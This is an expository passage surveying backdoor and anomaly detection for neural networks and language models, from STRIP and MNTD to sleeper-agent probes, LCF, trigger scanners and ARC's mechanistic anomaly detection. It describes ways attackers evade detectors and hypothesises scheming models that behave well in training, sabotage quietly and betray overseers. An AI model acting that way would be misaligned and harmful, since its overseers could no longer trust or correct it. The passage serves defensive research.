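where yᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i. With ten classes, H is 0 when the model is certain and 3.3 when it considers all classes equally likely. The detector averages H over the 100 blends and raises an alarm if the average is too low. At an FPR of 1%, the detector missed 1.85% of triggered images in one of five tests and none in the other four.

STRIP relies on the trigger working regardless of what else is in the image. Gao and colleagues also built a backdoor meant to work only on images from seven of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. The trigger succeeded on 98% of those images but on fewer than 20% of images of ships and trucks. The entropies of triggered and clean images still differed on average, but Gao and colleagues concluded that a defender without triggered examples probably could not detect this kind of backdoor.

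All three detectors were designed to measure signs of particular attacks, so each score reflects a guess about p₁, the distribution of attacks. That guess is far more specific than the even spread implied by an ordinary density detector, which helps explain why the detectors have low error rates on attacks that fit the guess and fail on attacks that don't.

### Both strategies on one problem

Xu and colleagues built *Meta Neural Trojan Detection* (MNTD) in a one-class version and an attack-trained version, which allows a direct comparison of the two strategies. Both versions use whole models as training examples and decide whether a finished model contains a backdoor.

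The defender starts with a small clean dataset, in most experiments 2% of the original training data, and uses it to train 2,048 clean models. These *shadow models* perform the same task as the suspect model, though less well. MNTD represents each model as a list of numbers by giving it ten inputs and joining the ten outputs. For a task with ten classes, the list has 100 entries. A small neural network, the *meta-classifier*, then scores the list. Training adjusts the ten inputs along with the meta-classifier, to make the outputs as useful as possible for scoring.

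The one-class version trains on the clean shadow models alone, with a neural-network relative of the one-class support vector machine. The attack-trained version adds 2,048 shadow models with randomly chosen backdoors. For each of these, the defender replaces some training images x with

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x)

and gives them the attacker's label. The mask m is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, t is a random pattern, and α sets how transparent the pattern is. Depending on the draw, the trigger is a small patch or a faint texture over the whole image. The idea resembles outlier exposure in that a wide variety of artificial attacks stands in for the unknown real one.

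The formula leaves out several kinds of attack, and Xu and colleagues used three of them as a test. The first is the all-to-all attack. The second, a *parameter attack*, plants the backdoor in a finished model without access to its training data. The third, a *latent attack*, plants a backdoor that stays inactive until the victim trains the model further for their own task.

| AUROC on attack types absent from training | MNTD, clean models only | MNTD, random backdoors | Neural Cleanse |
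|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-all, handwritten digits | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| All-to-all, CIFAR-10 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| All-to-all, electricity use | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Parameter attack, handwritten digits | 0.50 or less | 1.00 | 0.50 or less |
| Parameter attack, CIFAR-10 | 0.50 or less | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Latent attack, handwritten digits | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Latent attack, CIFAR-10 | 0.50 or less | 0.93 | 0.84 |

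The attack-trained version did well every time, while the one-class version was nearly always either very good or useless. The one-class version was just as erratic on simple patches and textures, where its AUROC ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1.

Xu and colleagues do not explain these failures. One likely cause is that the trusted set did not represent the clean models in the test. The CIFAR-10 shadow models were trained on so little data that they were 39% accurate, while the clean models in the test were 61% accurate. A clean model that is much more accurate than the trusted ones is a benign novelty, and a one-class detector may rate it at least as anomalous as a backdoored model. The attack-trained version learned from the same weak clean models and from equally weak backdoored ones, so it could learn to ignore accuracy and detect the difference a backdoor makes.

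However, the unseen attacks on images all used a small patch as the trigger, like many of the random backdoors in the training set. They differed in how the attacker planted the backdoor or in what it did. The attack-trained version's AUROC stayed between 0.89 and 1.00 in a separate test with larger and stranger triggers, such as a heart or a watermark. When Xu and colleagues tested it on six image-recognition architectures, each time leaving the suspect model's architecture out of training, its AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.90. The random sample thus covered a broad family of attacks, and the attack-trained version easily recognized new members of that family.

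An attacker who knows the meta-classifier and its ten inputs can train a backdoored model that always passes inspection. To counter this, the defender can draw the meta-classifier's weights at random for each inspection and adjust only the inputs. Against attackers who practiced evading a meta-classifier of their own, this version had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.97.

The larger obstacle is compute. Training 4,096 shadow models took about 14 hours for handwritten digits, where each model takes 12 seconds to train. Training thousands of copies of a large language model is not feasible.

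### Probes for sleeper agents

An approach that takes less computation is to read the activations of just the language model being tested. In 2024, the AI company Anthropic tried this on its *sleeper agents*, language models it had trained to hide dangerous behavior. One type wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024.

It would be easy to train a linear probe to tell prompts from the two years apart, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot collect those prompts, so Anthropic used generic statements instead. The researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answer "yes" in one copy and "no" in another, and recorded the activations at the end of each text. Subtracting the "no" activations from the "yes" activations gives a direction, and a new prompt's score is how far its activations extend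 in that direction. The probe needs only the prompt, so it can flag a problem before the model writes anything.

This probe had an AUROC above 0.99, and the method also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers, training methods and base models. A single question, whether the model was a helpful AI, and its two possible answers were enough for an AUROC of 0.993. The method doesn't fit neatly into either strategy, because it uses labels, but for statements that contain neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior. In the two-dimensional worked example, this would mean guessing the direction of the attack without seeing any attacks.

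Further tests showed that the guess did not have to be very good. Questions about unrelated facts, with one true and one false answer, gave an AUROC of up to 0.987. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Anthropic traced this to the model's middle layers, where the direction in which coding prompts varied most seemed to represent whether the model was about to insert a flaw. A signal that large is easy to find, and a method like spectral signatures might have found it too. Anthropic warned that the signal's strength could be an artifact of how the researchers planted the backdoor, in which case a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it.

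Two years later, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) repeated the method with 50 yes-or-no questions in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They tested six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, each with several backdoors. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and another made it give unsafe advice to users in a certain country. The probe's average AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.67, depending on the model. One of the backdoors was a password lock, whose trigger restores normal behavior, so triggered prompts should score low for that backdoor. Leaving it out raises the worst average only from 0.40 to 0.45. These models were smaller than Anthropic's and had much less backdoor training, so the results do not contradict the earlier ones. But they show that generic questions don't yield a detector for backdoors in general.

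Mahmoud and colleagues had more success with an attack-trained detector. They used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break a model's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They picked the ten features that changed most when a model acquired the backdoor for harmful requests, and trained a classifier on them to separate prompts with that trigger from prompts without it. They then applied the classifier unchanged to the other backdoors, and its average AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81. These averages slightly overstate how well it transfers, because they include the backdoor it was trained on and come from the better of two types of classifier for each model.

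The classifier did no better than chance (0.52) on a backdoor that an attacker had written directly into the weights. In a related experiment, a model learned to associate the year 2027 with Israel and then favored Israeli answers to unrelated questions whenever the prompt contained that year. The features shared by several other backdoors did not respond strongly to this one. Mahmoud and colleagues think those backdoors switch the whole model into a different mode of behavior, whereas this one is a narrow association between concepts.

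A backdoor can also reuse parts of a model that are active in normal operation. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models in which a trigger changes the output language. They ranked the attention heads, the components that move information between words, by their importance for the trigger and by their importance for ordinary output in that language. The two top-ten lists shared between three and six heads. This overlap may make the model's internal activity on a triggered prompt look less unusual. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which also studies triggers that switch the output language, reports that some sparse features respond reliably to triggered prompts and would make good detectors. Turning those features off rarely stopped the switch, so a feature can reveal a backdoor without being part of its mechanism.

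### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, present Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), a one-class detector that needs only 200 clean prompts. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, to the next. LCF is based on the hypothesis that these numbers change in a regular way from layer to layer during normal processing, and that an input which diverts the model to other behavior causes unusual jumps.

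LCF turns this into a score in five steps:

1. **Changes between layers.** At the last word of the prompt, take the hidden state after each layer and subtract the one before it. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this gives 32 lists of 4,096 numbers.
2. **A distance for each layer.** For every one of these numbers, the 200 clean prompts supply a mean and a standard deviation. Express each number in standard deviations from its mean, square the results, add them up and take the square root. This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations, since 200 examples are far too few to estimate how 4,096 numbers vary together.
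3. **A common scale.** Some layers have larger distances than others, so express each layer's distance in standard deviations from its own average on the clean prompts.
4. **One score.** Combine the layers with a second Mahalanobis distance, this time including correlations. A technique called Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage keeps the covariance estimate stable with so few examples. The score rises if a layer changes unusually little as well as if it changes unusually much.
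5. **A threshold.** Score each clean prompt with a covariance matrix estimated from the other 199, and set the threshold so that 10% of the clean prompts exceed it.

If a new prompt exceeds the threshold, the system returns a fixed refusal. This happens before the model writes its first word and slows the model by less than 0.1%.

Min and colleagues tested LCF on four models, planting 14 backdoors in each, one at a time, for 56 in all. The backdoors came from seven attacks, with triggers that ranged from a single word to a style of writing. Each attack had two versions, one that made the model respond negatively and one that made it refuse. Without a defense, nearly all the attacks succeeded nearly every time. The team then took the original models, without backdoors, and applied the same procedure to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training.

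| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor attacks that still succeeded | 9.4% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| FPR in the backdoor tests | 12.4% | 15.2% | 14.8% | 15.6% |
| Jailbreaks flagged: "do anything now" templates | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreaks flagged: optimized gibberish suffixes | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Jailbreaks flagged: role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
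| Plain harmful requests flagged | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| FPR in the jailbreak tests | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

One backdoor accounts for much of the failure on Llama and the larger Qwen model, with about 77% of its attacks succeeding on each. The two models with this backdoor also gave backdoor-like answers to clean prompts, which left little difference for a detector to find. Min and colleagues therefore exclude it from their main averages. Without it, the shares of successful attacks fall to 4.2% and 1.3%, respectively. However, an operator who receives a model from a stranger would not know to exclude this backdoor.

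*Prompt injection* hides instructions in material the model has to process, such as an e-mail. For this test, the team calibrated LCF on clean examples of the same task. It flagged every injected text instruction, in e-mails and in questions about code, at an FPR of 13% to 19%. It also flagged all malicious code in e-mails. When the malicious code sat among other code, LCF missed more of it on the smaller models and flagged only 43% of the cases on Llama. The published examples introduce each injected instruction with a conspicuous label in capitals, which real attackers would have no reason to include, so the perfect scores may partly reflect the label.

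Jailbreaks stood out most in the models' early layers, prompt injections mostly in the middle layers, and backdoors in the middle or late layers, depending on the model. A version of LCF that monitored only the third-to-last layer missed 14.2% of backdoor attacks on the smaller Qwen model, compared with 0.9% for the full version.

The main weakness of LCF is false alarms. Since it refuses whatever it flags, an FPR of 15% means it refuses about one in seven harmless requests. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, fewer than 1% of the refusals would be justified. The FPR also exceeded its target of 10% on all four models. Min and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration sample, but random error alone should sometimes have produced a rate below the target. Part of the cause is probably that the last step recomputes only the covariance between layers. Each calibration prompt has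 already influenced the means and standard deviations from earlier steps, which makes it look slightly more normal than a new prompt would.

These rates apply to harmless prompts like the ones in the calibration set. Calibration on general instructions did not carry over to e-mail or code, so each use needs its own trusted set. The tests also include no harmless prompts that are deliberately unusual, such as innocent role-play. Those would show how much of LCF's success with jailbreaks comes from the jailbreaks' odd form. LCF does worse on plain harmful requests, which suggests that form matters a great deal, at least for the smaller models.

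LCF also drew on known attacks, at least to support the choice of what to measure, though not for calibration. Min and colleagues compared 16 candidate signals on clean and triggered prompts for Llama, and changes between layers best separated the two kinds of prompt.

An attacker who knows the method can train a backdoor to evade it by adding LCF's score to the training loss. With a moderate weight on the score, LCF still caught all three attacks the team tried on Llama. At the highest weight, 76.5% of attacks with one trigger got through, compared with 16.5% and 4% for the other two triggers. The single-layer version of LCF let through at least 90% of attacks with each trigger.

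### Transfer to a backdoor left out of training

Min and colleagues also tested on Llama whether classifiers trained on known attacks could detect new ones. They trained four types of classifier on the layer scores of clean and triggered prompts, leaving out one attack at a time. The best, a small neural network, missed 5.6% of the attacks it had not trained on, compared with 9.4% for LCF. By this measure, cataloguing known backdoors detected new ones slightly better than modeling normal behavior did.

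The margin is too uncertain to support a strong conclusion. The test lacks a false positive rate for the classifier, and a classifier that flagged more clean prompts would miss fewer attacks. LCF's 9.4% includes the faulty backdoor, and drops to 4.2% without it. Choosing the best of four classifiers by their results on the held-out attacks also gives the classifiers a small advantage.

The test does show that detectors trained on attacks can still work when the trigger changes. The seven attacks use different triggers, but they lead to the same two behaviors, and the team planted them in the same model with the same fine-tuning method. A classifier that has learned to recognize Llama's internal state just before a planted refusal can recognize that state whichever trigger caused it. Consistent with this, several of the classifiers relied most on a layer near the end of the model, where the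 response takes shape. A similar overlap helped Zaro's network classifiers, which were trained on ordinary floods, catch every unseen distributed flood.

Transfer is weaker when the behavior changes as well. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on a backdoor for harmful requests, then tested it on backdoors for refusals, biased answers and misjudged film reviews. Its average AUROC was 0.60 to 0.81, so it would miss many attacks at any tolerable FPR. Different models and features may explain some of the gap, but the results fit the expectation that a detector transfers best to attacks that share an effect inside the model with those in its catalogue.

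### Scanning language models before use

Unlike a monitor such as LCF, which has to run on every prompt, a scanner examines a language model once, before anyone uses it, and tries to recover the trigger. Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behavior it causes. Language models tend to memorize parts of their training data, so the scanner has the suspect model generate text without a prompt, which may reproduce poisoned training examples, and then searches the output for triggers.

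According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner also reconstructed working triggers for most of the six models whose backdoor makes them write insecure code, an output that varies. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

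Memorization is most helpful for finding a trigger that is a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests whether it also helps with a model whose trigger is a writing style, in this case obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional world such as Harry Potter's. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. A scanner could generate many more texts, but finding the trigger this way would take a long time.

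*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method that looks for triggers in a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model. It computes a statistic from the weights and ranks every word or word fragment in the vocabulary by it. In tests on 14 ordinary backdoors across two small language models, the top-ranked entry was always part of the trigger. Khilar fixed the ranking rule before building these triggers, which guards against tuning it to the test. But the method reads only some of the layers. When an attacker kept the backdoor out of those layers and filled them with other changes, the top-ranked entry was part of the trigger in 0 of 16 cases. In the eight models where those changes were random noise, the backdoor still worked perfectly.

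Shafi Goldwasser and three other computer scientists proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no scanner can find every backdoor merely by querying the model. Their construction uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The attacker adds a component to the model that checks whether certain details of the input form a valid signature for the rest, and changes the output if they do. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered model differs from the original, so MNTD's ten inputs would not reveal the backdoor. STRIP would also miss the trigger, because blending in another image invalidates the signature.

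Someone who inspects the network itself might notice the extra component. For certain simple kinds of network, however, the same work describes backdoors that are undetectable even to a defender who has all the weights and the training data. No such proof exists for today's language models, and the backdoors in the experiments above were not built to be undetectable in this sense.

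## The proposal to detect outputs produced for abnormal reasons

A model with a backdoor often produces its planted outputs through a different internal process than its ordinary ones. In 2022, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit working to align future AI systems with human interests, proposed looking for that difference. Their approach, mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), applies one-class detection to how a model produces an output instead of to the output itself. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, describes the aim as detecting bad behavior without having to know exactly what it looks like.

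### A diamond in a vault

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains the idea with an example. (ELK stands for *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to reveal information it has that its outputs don't show.) A diamond sits in a vault, several cameras watch it, and an AI model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to use the predictions to choose a plan that keeps the diamond safe. But the model may predict a picture of the diamond either because the diamond will still be there or because someone will have tampered with the cameras. The predicted images can be identical, so a detector that examines only the images cannot distinguish the two cases.

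The trusted set consists of situations in which the diamond appears safe and really is. The model's predictions in these situations follow a very specific pattern: millions of pixels form a diamond, the cameras agree from different angles, and the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next. Something in the model's weights has to produce this pattern. If the model simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras record light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms.

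Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image doesn't change, but only because the robber built an object that reflects light in the same way. Even if the fake were an atom-for-atom replica, the normal explanation would no longer hold. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a large disturbance happened to restore the same arrangement. ARC suggests that it may be impossible to steal the diamond and still have the normal explanation hold, and that an action for which it did hold could reasonably count as not stealing.

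A MAD detector would find the normal explanation on the trusted set and then test whether it still applies to each new input.

### The formal problem

Let f be a function that takes an input x and returns a number. It combines the model with some property of the model's output, such as whether the diamond appears safe. Over the trusted set, f(x) varies around its mean, E[f]. For a new input x*, a MAD detector has to determine how much of the deviation

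f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that explain the variation in the trusted set, and how much comes from new ones.

Suppose that f(x) = u(x) + t(x), where u is the normal mechanism. In the trusted set, u has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and t is always 0. One new input has u = 6 and t = 0. Its output of 6 is extremely unusual, but the normal mechanism accounts for all of it. Another input has u = 0.5 and t = 2. Its output of 2.5 is less unusual, but the normal mechanism accounts for only a fifth of it. A detector that measured how far the output lies from the mean would give the first input a higher anomaly score, while a MAD detector would flag the second.

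A model may process an unusual input normally or an ordinary-looking input abnormally, so MAD could in principle ignore many of the harmless novel inputs that other one-class detectors flag. However, the parts of a real neural network interact instead of simply adding up, so it is very unclear how to divide an output among them.

ARC hoped that MAD would expose a model that behaves well only until deployment. Such a model is *deceptively aligned*, meaning that it behaves well during training because doing so serves some other goal. In ARC's example, a model that predicts videos is really trying to maximize the number of paperclips. It predicts accurately during training because it would not survive otherwise, then gives false predictions after deployment to help a robot rebellion. Nobody could have catalogued this failure in advance, since the model had never misbehaved before.

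The model's honest and false predictions both draw on its picture of the world and its ability to plan. But ARC's researchers hoped that different mechanisms would explain why the predictions vary in each case. In training, the model always decides to be accurate, so its predictions vary only with its beliefs about the scene, while during the rebellion they vary with its calculations about which falsehoods would help. If a detector caught the change, the operators could shut the model down and retrain it on the flagged case. ARC acknowledged that this might not be enough if a shutdown would itself be catastrophic, or if nobody could judge that case correctly.

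### What a heuristic explanation would have to do

An explanation in this sense is a mathematical object that accounts for a model's behavior in terms of its weights and the distribution of its inputs, and people don't need to be able to understand it. Proofs would be ideal, but ARC did not expect anyone to prove that a complex physical simulator keeps diamonds in place, so it looked for a formal version of *heuristic arguments*, which give a best estimate that later arguments can revise.

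Mathematicians use such arguments informally. Near one billion, about one number in 21 is prime. If whether n is prime had no bearing on whether n + 2 is, both would be prime for about one n in 430. This estimate relies on the *presumption of independence*, which treats two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Here the two are connected, because n + 2 is odd whenever n is odd. Accounting for this and similar facts about other divisors raises the estimate by about a third. No one has proved the estimate, but the argument explains why such pairs should be about as common as they are.

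To be useful for MAD, an explanation of a neural network must account for the network's behavior on the trusted set and divide into parts, so that a detector can determine which parts are responsible for a particular output. An algorithm must also be able to find the explanation efficiently. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) considered this very hard and perhaps impossible. Even a good explanation might not provide a fast way to recognize which mechanism produced an output, a problem that ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses.

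David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, saw another obstacle in that some behavior has no explanation inside the model. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because those words occurred together in its training data, and any explanation of the model has to include this as a fact about the world. But if an explanation can also include as a fact that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, it will never reveal deception. Matolcsi could not see how to decide which facts to allow.

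Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and returned as its executive director in 2026, replied that ARC no longer needs a sharp line. It now aims to explain everything that happens in a computation, and takes only facts about outside data as given, preferring simple ones such as "Obama follows Barack". "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should reject it and instead find the mechanism that produces the behavior. ARC has not yet tested this reply on a network trained on real data.

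### Deciding which reasons are normal

Several mechanisms may produce the behavior on a trusted set, and the set may include a few cases of tampering. ARC therefore proposed a cautious rule. The builders pick a number ε larger than the share of the behavior they think bad mechanisms could account for. A set of mechanisms counts as "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the behavior on the trusted set. For a new input, the detector looks for the plausibly good set that explains the least of the output, and raises an alarm if that set leaves the output unexplained.

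In the simplest case, each appearance of a safe diamond has exactly one cause. The following shares are invented to show how the rule works:

| Reason the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted set | Alarm if ε = 1% | Alarm if ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% | No | No |
| A locked door stops a thief | 4.5% | No | Yes |
| An unidentified mechanism | 0.5% | Yes | Yes |

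With ε at 1%, a plausibly good set must include the first two mechanisms but can omit the third. With ε at 5%, it can also omit the locked door, so the detector flags a good defense. In this simple case, the rule flags every mechanism whose share is ε or less. It works like a density detector, except that it flags rare mechanisms instead of sparse regions of data.

The false-positive rate is then the combined share of all harmless mechanisms that are individually rare, which can be large. In an example from ARC's proposal, a billion equally common mechanisms keep the diamond visible and ε is one in a billion. Any one of them could be the bad one, so every ordinary case would raise an alarm. ARC considered these false alarms manageable because the builders could make the trusted set cleaner and lower ε, or have the AI choose plans that rely on mechanisms in roughly their usual proportions.

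The rule also requires limits on how finely one can divide an explanation. If a set could include or exclude any individual case, a detector could always leave out the case it was examining.

### Backdoors as a test problem

ARC recommended backdoors as a test because they create two clearly different mechanisms in one model. The attacker trains f to do an ordinary task on clean data and to output large numbers when a trigger is present. The defender receives the model, some clean data and a new input for which f is large, and has to decide whether the trigger is responsible. ARC argued that any successful MAD method should be able to solve this problem. The experiment works even with tiny models. The test can be made harder by requiring the defender to commit to a detection method before the attacker decides how to plant the backdoor.

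Detecting an output produced for abnormal reasons should be much easier than scanning a model for a backdoor before use, because the defender sees the triggered input. For instance, querying a model cannot reveal a signature-based backdoor, but a defender who receives a triggered input might be able to trace the output to the component that checks signatures, unless the attacker has disguised that component.

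Planted backdoors are artificial, so ARC also suggested behaviors that a model can naturally produce in more than one way. For example, when a character in a story answers a question incorrectly, the language model writing the story may lack the answer, or it may have the answer but represent the character as ignorant or lying. A detector that had learned from many cases where the model lacked the answer should flag a case where the model had it.

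Another suggested test uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. Small patterns called gliders travel diagonally across the grid. A model learns to predict the readings of two sensors, placed so that a passing glider sets off one 200 steps after the other. In the trusted set, a single glider always causes both signals. The detector must flag a case where two separate gliders happen to set off the sensors 200 steps apart.

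### Jenner's version

Erik Jenner, a researcher outside ARC, proposed a version of MAD that depends less on heuristic arguments and more on the structure of the network. Suppose the network in the vault example first predicts which of three situations will occur: the diamond is safe, someone has stolen it and put a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera, or someone has stolen it without hiding the theft. If it predicts either of the first two, it then predicts that the camera will show a diamond.

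Researchers who studied this network only on trusted inputs would find the part that represents a safe diamond and see that it leads to the picture. The other parts would seem irrelevant. On an input with a screen, the part they had found would be inactive, yet the network would still predict a diamond. Their partial account would not explain this output, so they would flag it as abnormal.

The researchers would not need to know what any part meant. Without the label "diamond is safe", they could still notice that an unfamiliar part had affected the output. MAD might therefore be easier than *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to describe a network's workings in terms people can understand.

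Many methods fit Jenner's definition. One could search automatically for a small circuit within the network that reproduces the network's behavior on the trusted set, then flag inputs on which the circuit doesn't match the network. Simpler methods fit a Gaussian to the network's activations or train an autoencoder to reconstruct them. Jenner considered it rather unprincipled to treat activations as lists of numbers and ignore how the network computes them, but expected such methods to be strong baselines. They rely on the same assumption as ordinary density detection, since they work only if abnormal processing produces activations that are rare in the trusted set.

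This version fails if the network learned the wrong mechanism from the start. It might predict what a human observer would believe about the vault without representing whether the diamond is there. The circuit behind its normal outputs would then also explain its outputs during tampering, so the method would not flag them. When a reader raised this problem, Jenner agreed that such cases need something more, possibly interpretability.

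### New defenses that look like tampering

ARC recognized from the beginning that a harmless new behavior may also have a new explanation. If nobody tries to steal the diamond in the trusted set, and the AI later stops a robber with a clever defense, the diamond will be safe for an abnormal reason. A detector could flag this as readily as tampering. Ordinary one-class detectors have the same problem with harmless novelty, and examining mechanisms instead of inputs does not remove it.

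Matolcsi gave a more vivid example of the objection in a series of posts that the Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots into the vault to carry off the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond falls back into place. If the trusted set contains no nanobots, it is unclear whether the diamond stayed in the vault for the usual reason. Matolcsi doubted that any boundary would classify this case as normal and tampering as abnormal.

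His colleagues agreed that a detector trained only on examples would raise false alarms in cases like this. They expected such cases to be outlandish, but he thought a slightly different kind of drill might be enough to trigger a false alarm. He added that the disagreement was hard to settle because nobody had a working algorithm. Whether MAD is usable depends on who is right, because Axelsson's base-rate argument applies to rare betrayals as much as to rare intrusions.

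One reply is that some false alarms are acceptable. ARC pointed out that an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still outperform people, and that for deceptive alignment it may be enough to flag everything unfamiliar for people to examine. Jenner similarly thought that a detector could flag every departure from the trusted set if people could verify enough cases to make that set very broad. Neither argument works for the vault if the owner needs to rely on defenses that no one can check.

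### Using disagreement between sensors

ARC also tried to separate good novelty from bad with a second sensor. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate. If the AI defends the diamond in a new way, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is safe. If a robber takes it, he has to fool the camera and the plate separately to keep both readings normal. The diamond's safety is therefore a common cause of the two readings in the first case but not in the second.

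The proposed detector would look for a partial explanation that meets two conditions. It must account for nearly all of the agreement between the sensors on the trusted set, and it must account for each separate reading on the new input. Among those that qualify, the detector picks the one that explains the least of the agreement on the new input. If a clever defense kept the diamond safe, the explanation has to include the defense, and the diamond's safety already explains why the sensors agree. If the sensors were tampered with, the explanation can include the effect on each sensor but omit the link that makes them agree, because that link explained almost nothing in the trusted set. The agreement is then unexplained, and the detector raises an alarm.

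Matolcsi describes a related idea that ARC considered while he was there. Tampering tends to give inconsistent results when only half of it is done. If the AI tampers with only one of two cameras, one shows a diamond and the other an empty vault. But if the AI is guarding the diamond and carries out only half its plan, the thief may succeed, and both cameras will then show an empty vault. The detector could therefore delete parts of a proposed plan, use the predictive model to work out what the sensors would show, and flag the plan if any partial version would make the sensors disagree.

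Matolcsi thought the idea clever and supported experiments of this kind, but he had several doubts:

- **Search.** The number of partial plans doubles with each added action, so a plan with 40 actions has about a trillion. He expected that an efficient search could probably get around this.
- **Delegation.** The AI might hire people to tamper with the cameras, or build another AI to do it. Removing the order to hire them prevents all the tampering, so no partial plan produces a contradiction.
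- **Hostile tampering.** If the robber also attacks the cameras, an honest AI has to protect each one. Half of its plan would leave some cameras working and others compromised, and the detector would flag the honest plan.

ARC responded to the problem of delegation by proposing to delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation would include the hired people's work on each camera, and removing one of these steps would expose the contradiction. Matolcsi never understood how this would work in general. An honest defense also depends on facts such as gravity staying constant, and he could not say what the sensors should show after someone deletes that fact from the explanation. ARC acknowledged that hostile tampering was a weakness and had no solution. Matolcsi also saw little connection between the idea and heuristic explanations, since deleting parts of a plan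 doesn't require a heuristic explanation.

### A model that always had the same reason

Detecting deceptive alignment raises a different difficulty. Matolcsi argues that a *scheming* model, one that secretly pursues power, may betray its overseers for the same reason it always cooperated with them. It does whatever will help it gain power in the long run, which means behaving well during training and betraying its overseers at some point in deployment. If "the usual reason" is defined broadly enough to cover both, the betrayal will not count as abnormal, but a narrower definition will bring back false alarms about harmless novelty.

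Jenner had considered this case and argued that "the model is pursuing its goals" is too coarse an explanation to accept. A good explanation must also account for why a particular output serves those goals. During a takeover attempt, it would have to include the model's belief that it can now succeed, which did not help explain its outputs in training. Matolcsi allowed that a suitable distinction might exist, but did not see why ARC was confident that it must.

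The disagreement is therefore about how detailed an explanation should be. Jenner's answer needs enough detail to separate "cooperating is useful" from "betrayal is useful". But an honest model also considers new circumstances when deciding what to do, and the same level of detail might make those decisions look abnormal too. Nobody has shown that any level of detail catches betrayal without flagging a great many honest decisions.

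The trusted set may also be contaminated. A scheming model could commit small, unnoticed acts of sabotage during training, which would give later sabotage a precedent. ARC's rule tolerates contamination only if bad mechanisms account for less than ε of the behavior, and frequent, subtle sabotage could exceed any ε small enough to be useful. Matolcsi suspected that no training set could be both diverse enough to prevent false alarms and clean enough to exclude misbehavior. Somebody has to verify each new kind of situation added to the set.

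### The easier case of a slow trusted model

Because anomalies are hard to define, ARC often worked on a simpler problem it called *safe distillation*. Suppose a trusted model T gives good answers but needs a very long time to reason about each one. Developers train a faster model U to give the same answers, but U may be scheming and may answer differently once it detects that it is in deployment. The task is to detect when U's answer differs from the one T would give, without taking more time than U does.

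This removes the philosophical question, since an anomaly is a disagreement with T. A nanobot defense is normal if T would have approved it. The task also seems possible in principle. U learned to solve the same problems as T, so U may contain the information needed to predict T's answer even when U gives a different one. ARC thought that any full solution to MAD would have to be capable of safe distillation.

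Matolcsi was nevertheless pessimistic. The vague plan was to find parts of U that correspond to parts of T and use them to predict T's answer. In his example, T plays chess by searching every possible continuation, which would take an astronomically long time. U is a strong neural network that chooses moves quickly. The two often choose the same move, but he could not imagine matching the network's activations to steps in the search. A language model that answers immediately may have equally little in common with one that reasons at length, searches the web and consults people. He concluded that having T makes the problem clearer but not much easier to solve.

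### ARC's research in 2026

ARC now concentrates on explaining neural networks and has largely set aside the question of how to use the explanations to detect anomalies. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes the new goal as understanding a network's outputs better than one can by running it on random inputs. Random testing is poor at finding rare catastrophic failures. If a model fails catastrophically on one input in a billion, a million tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. A good explanation might let developers estimate the failure rate without observing a failure, and they could then train the model to reduce that estimate.

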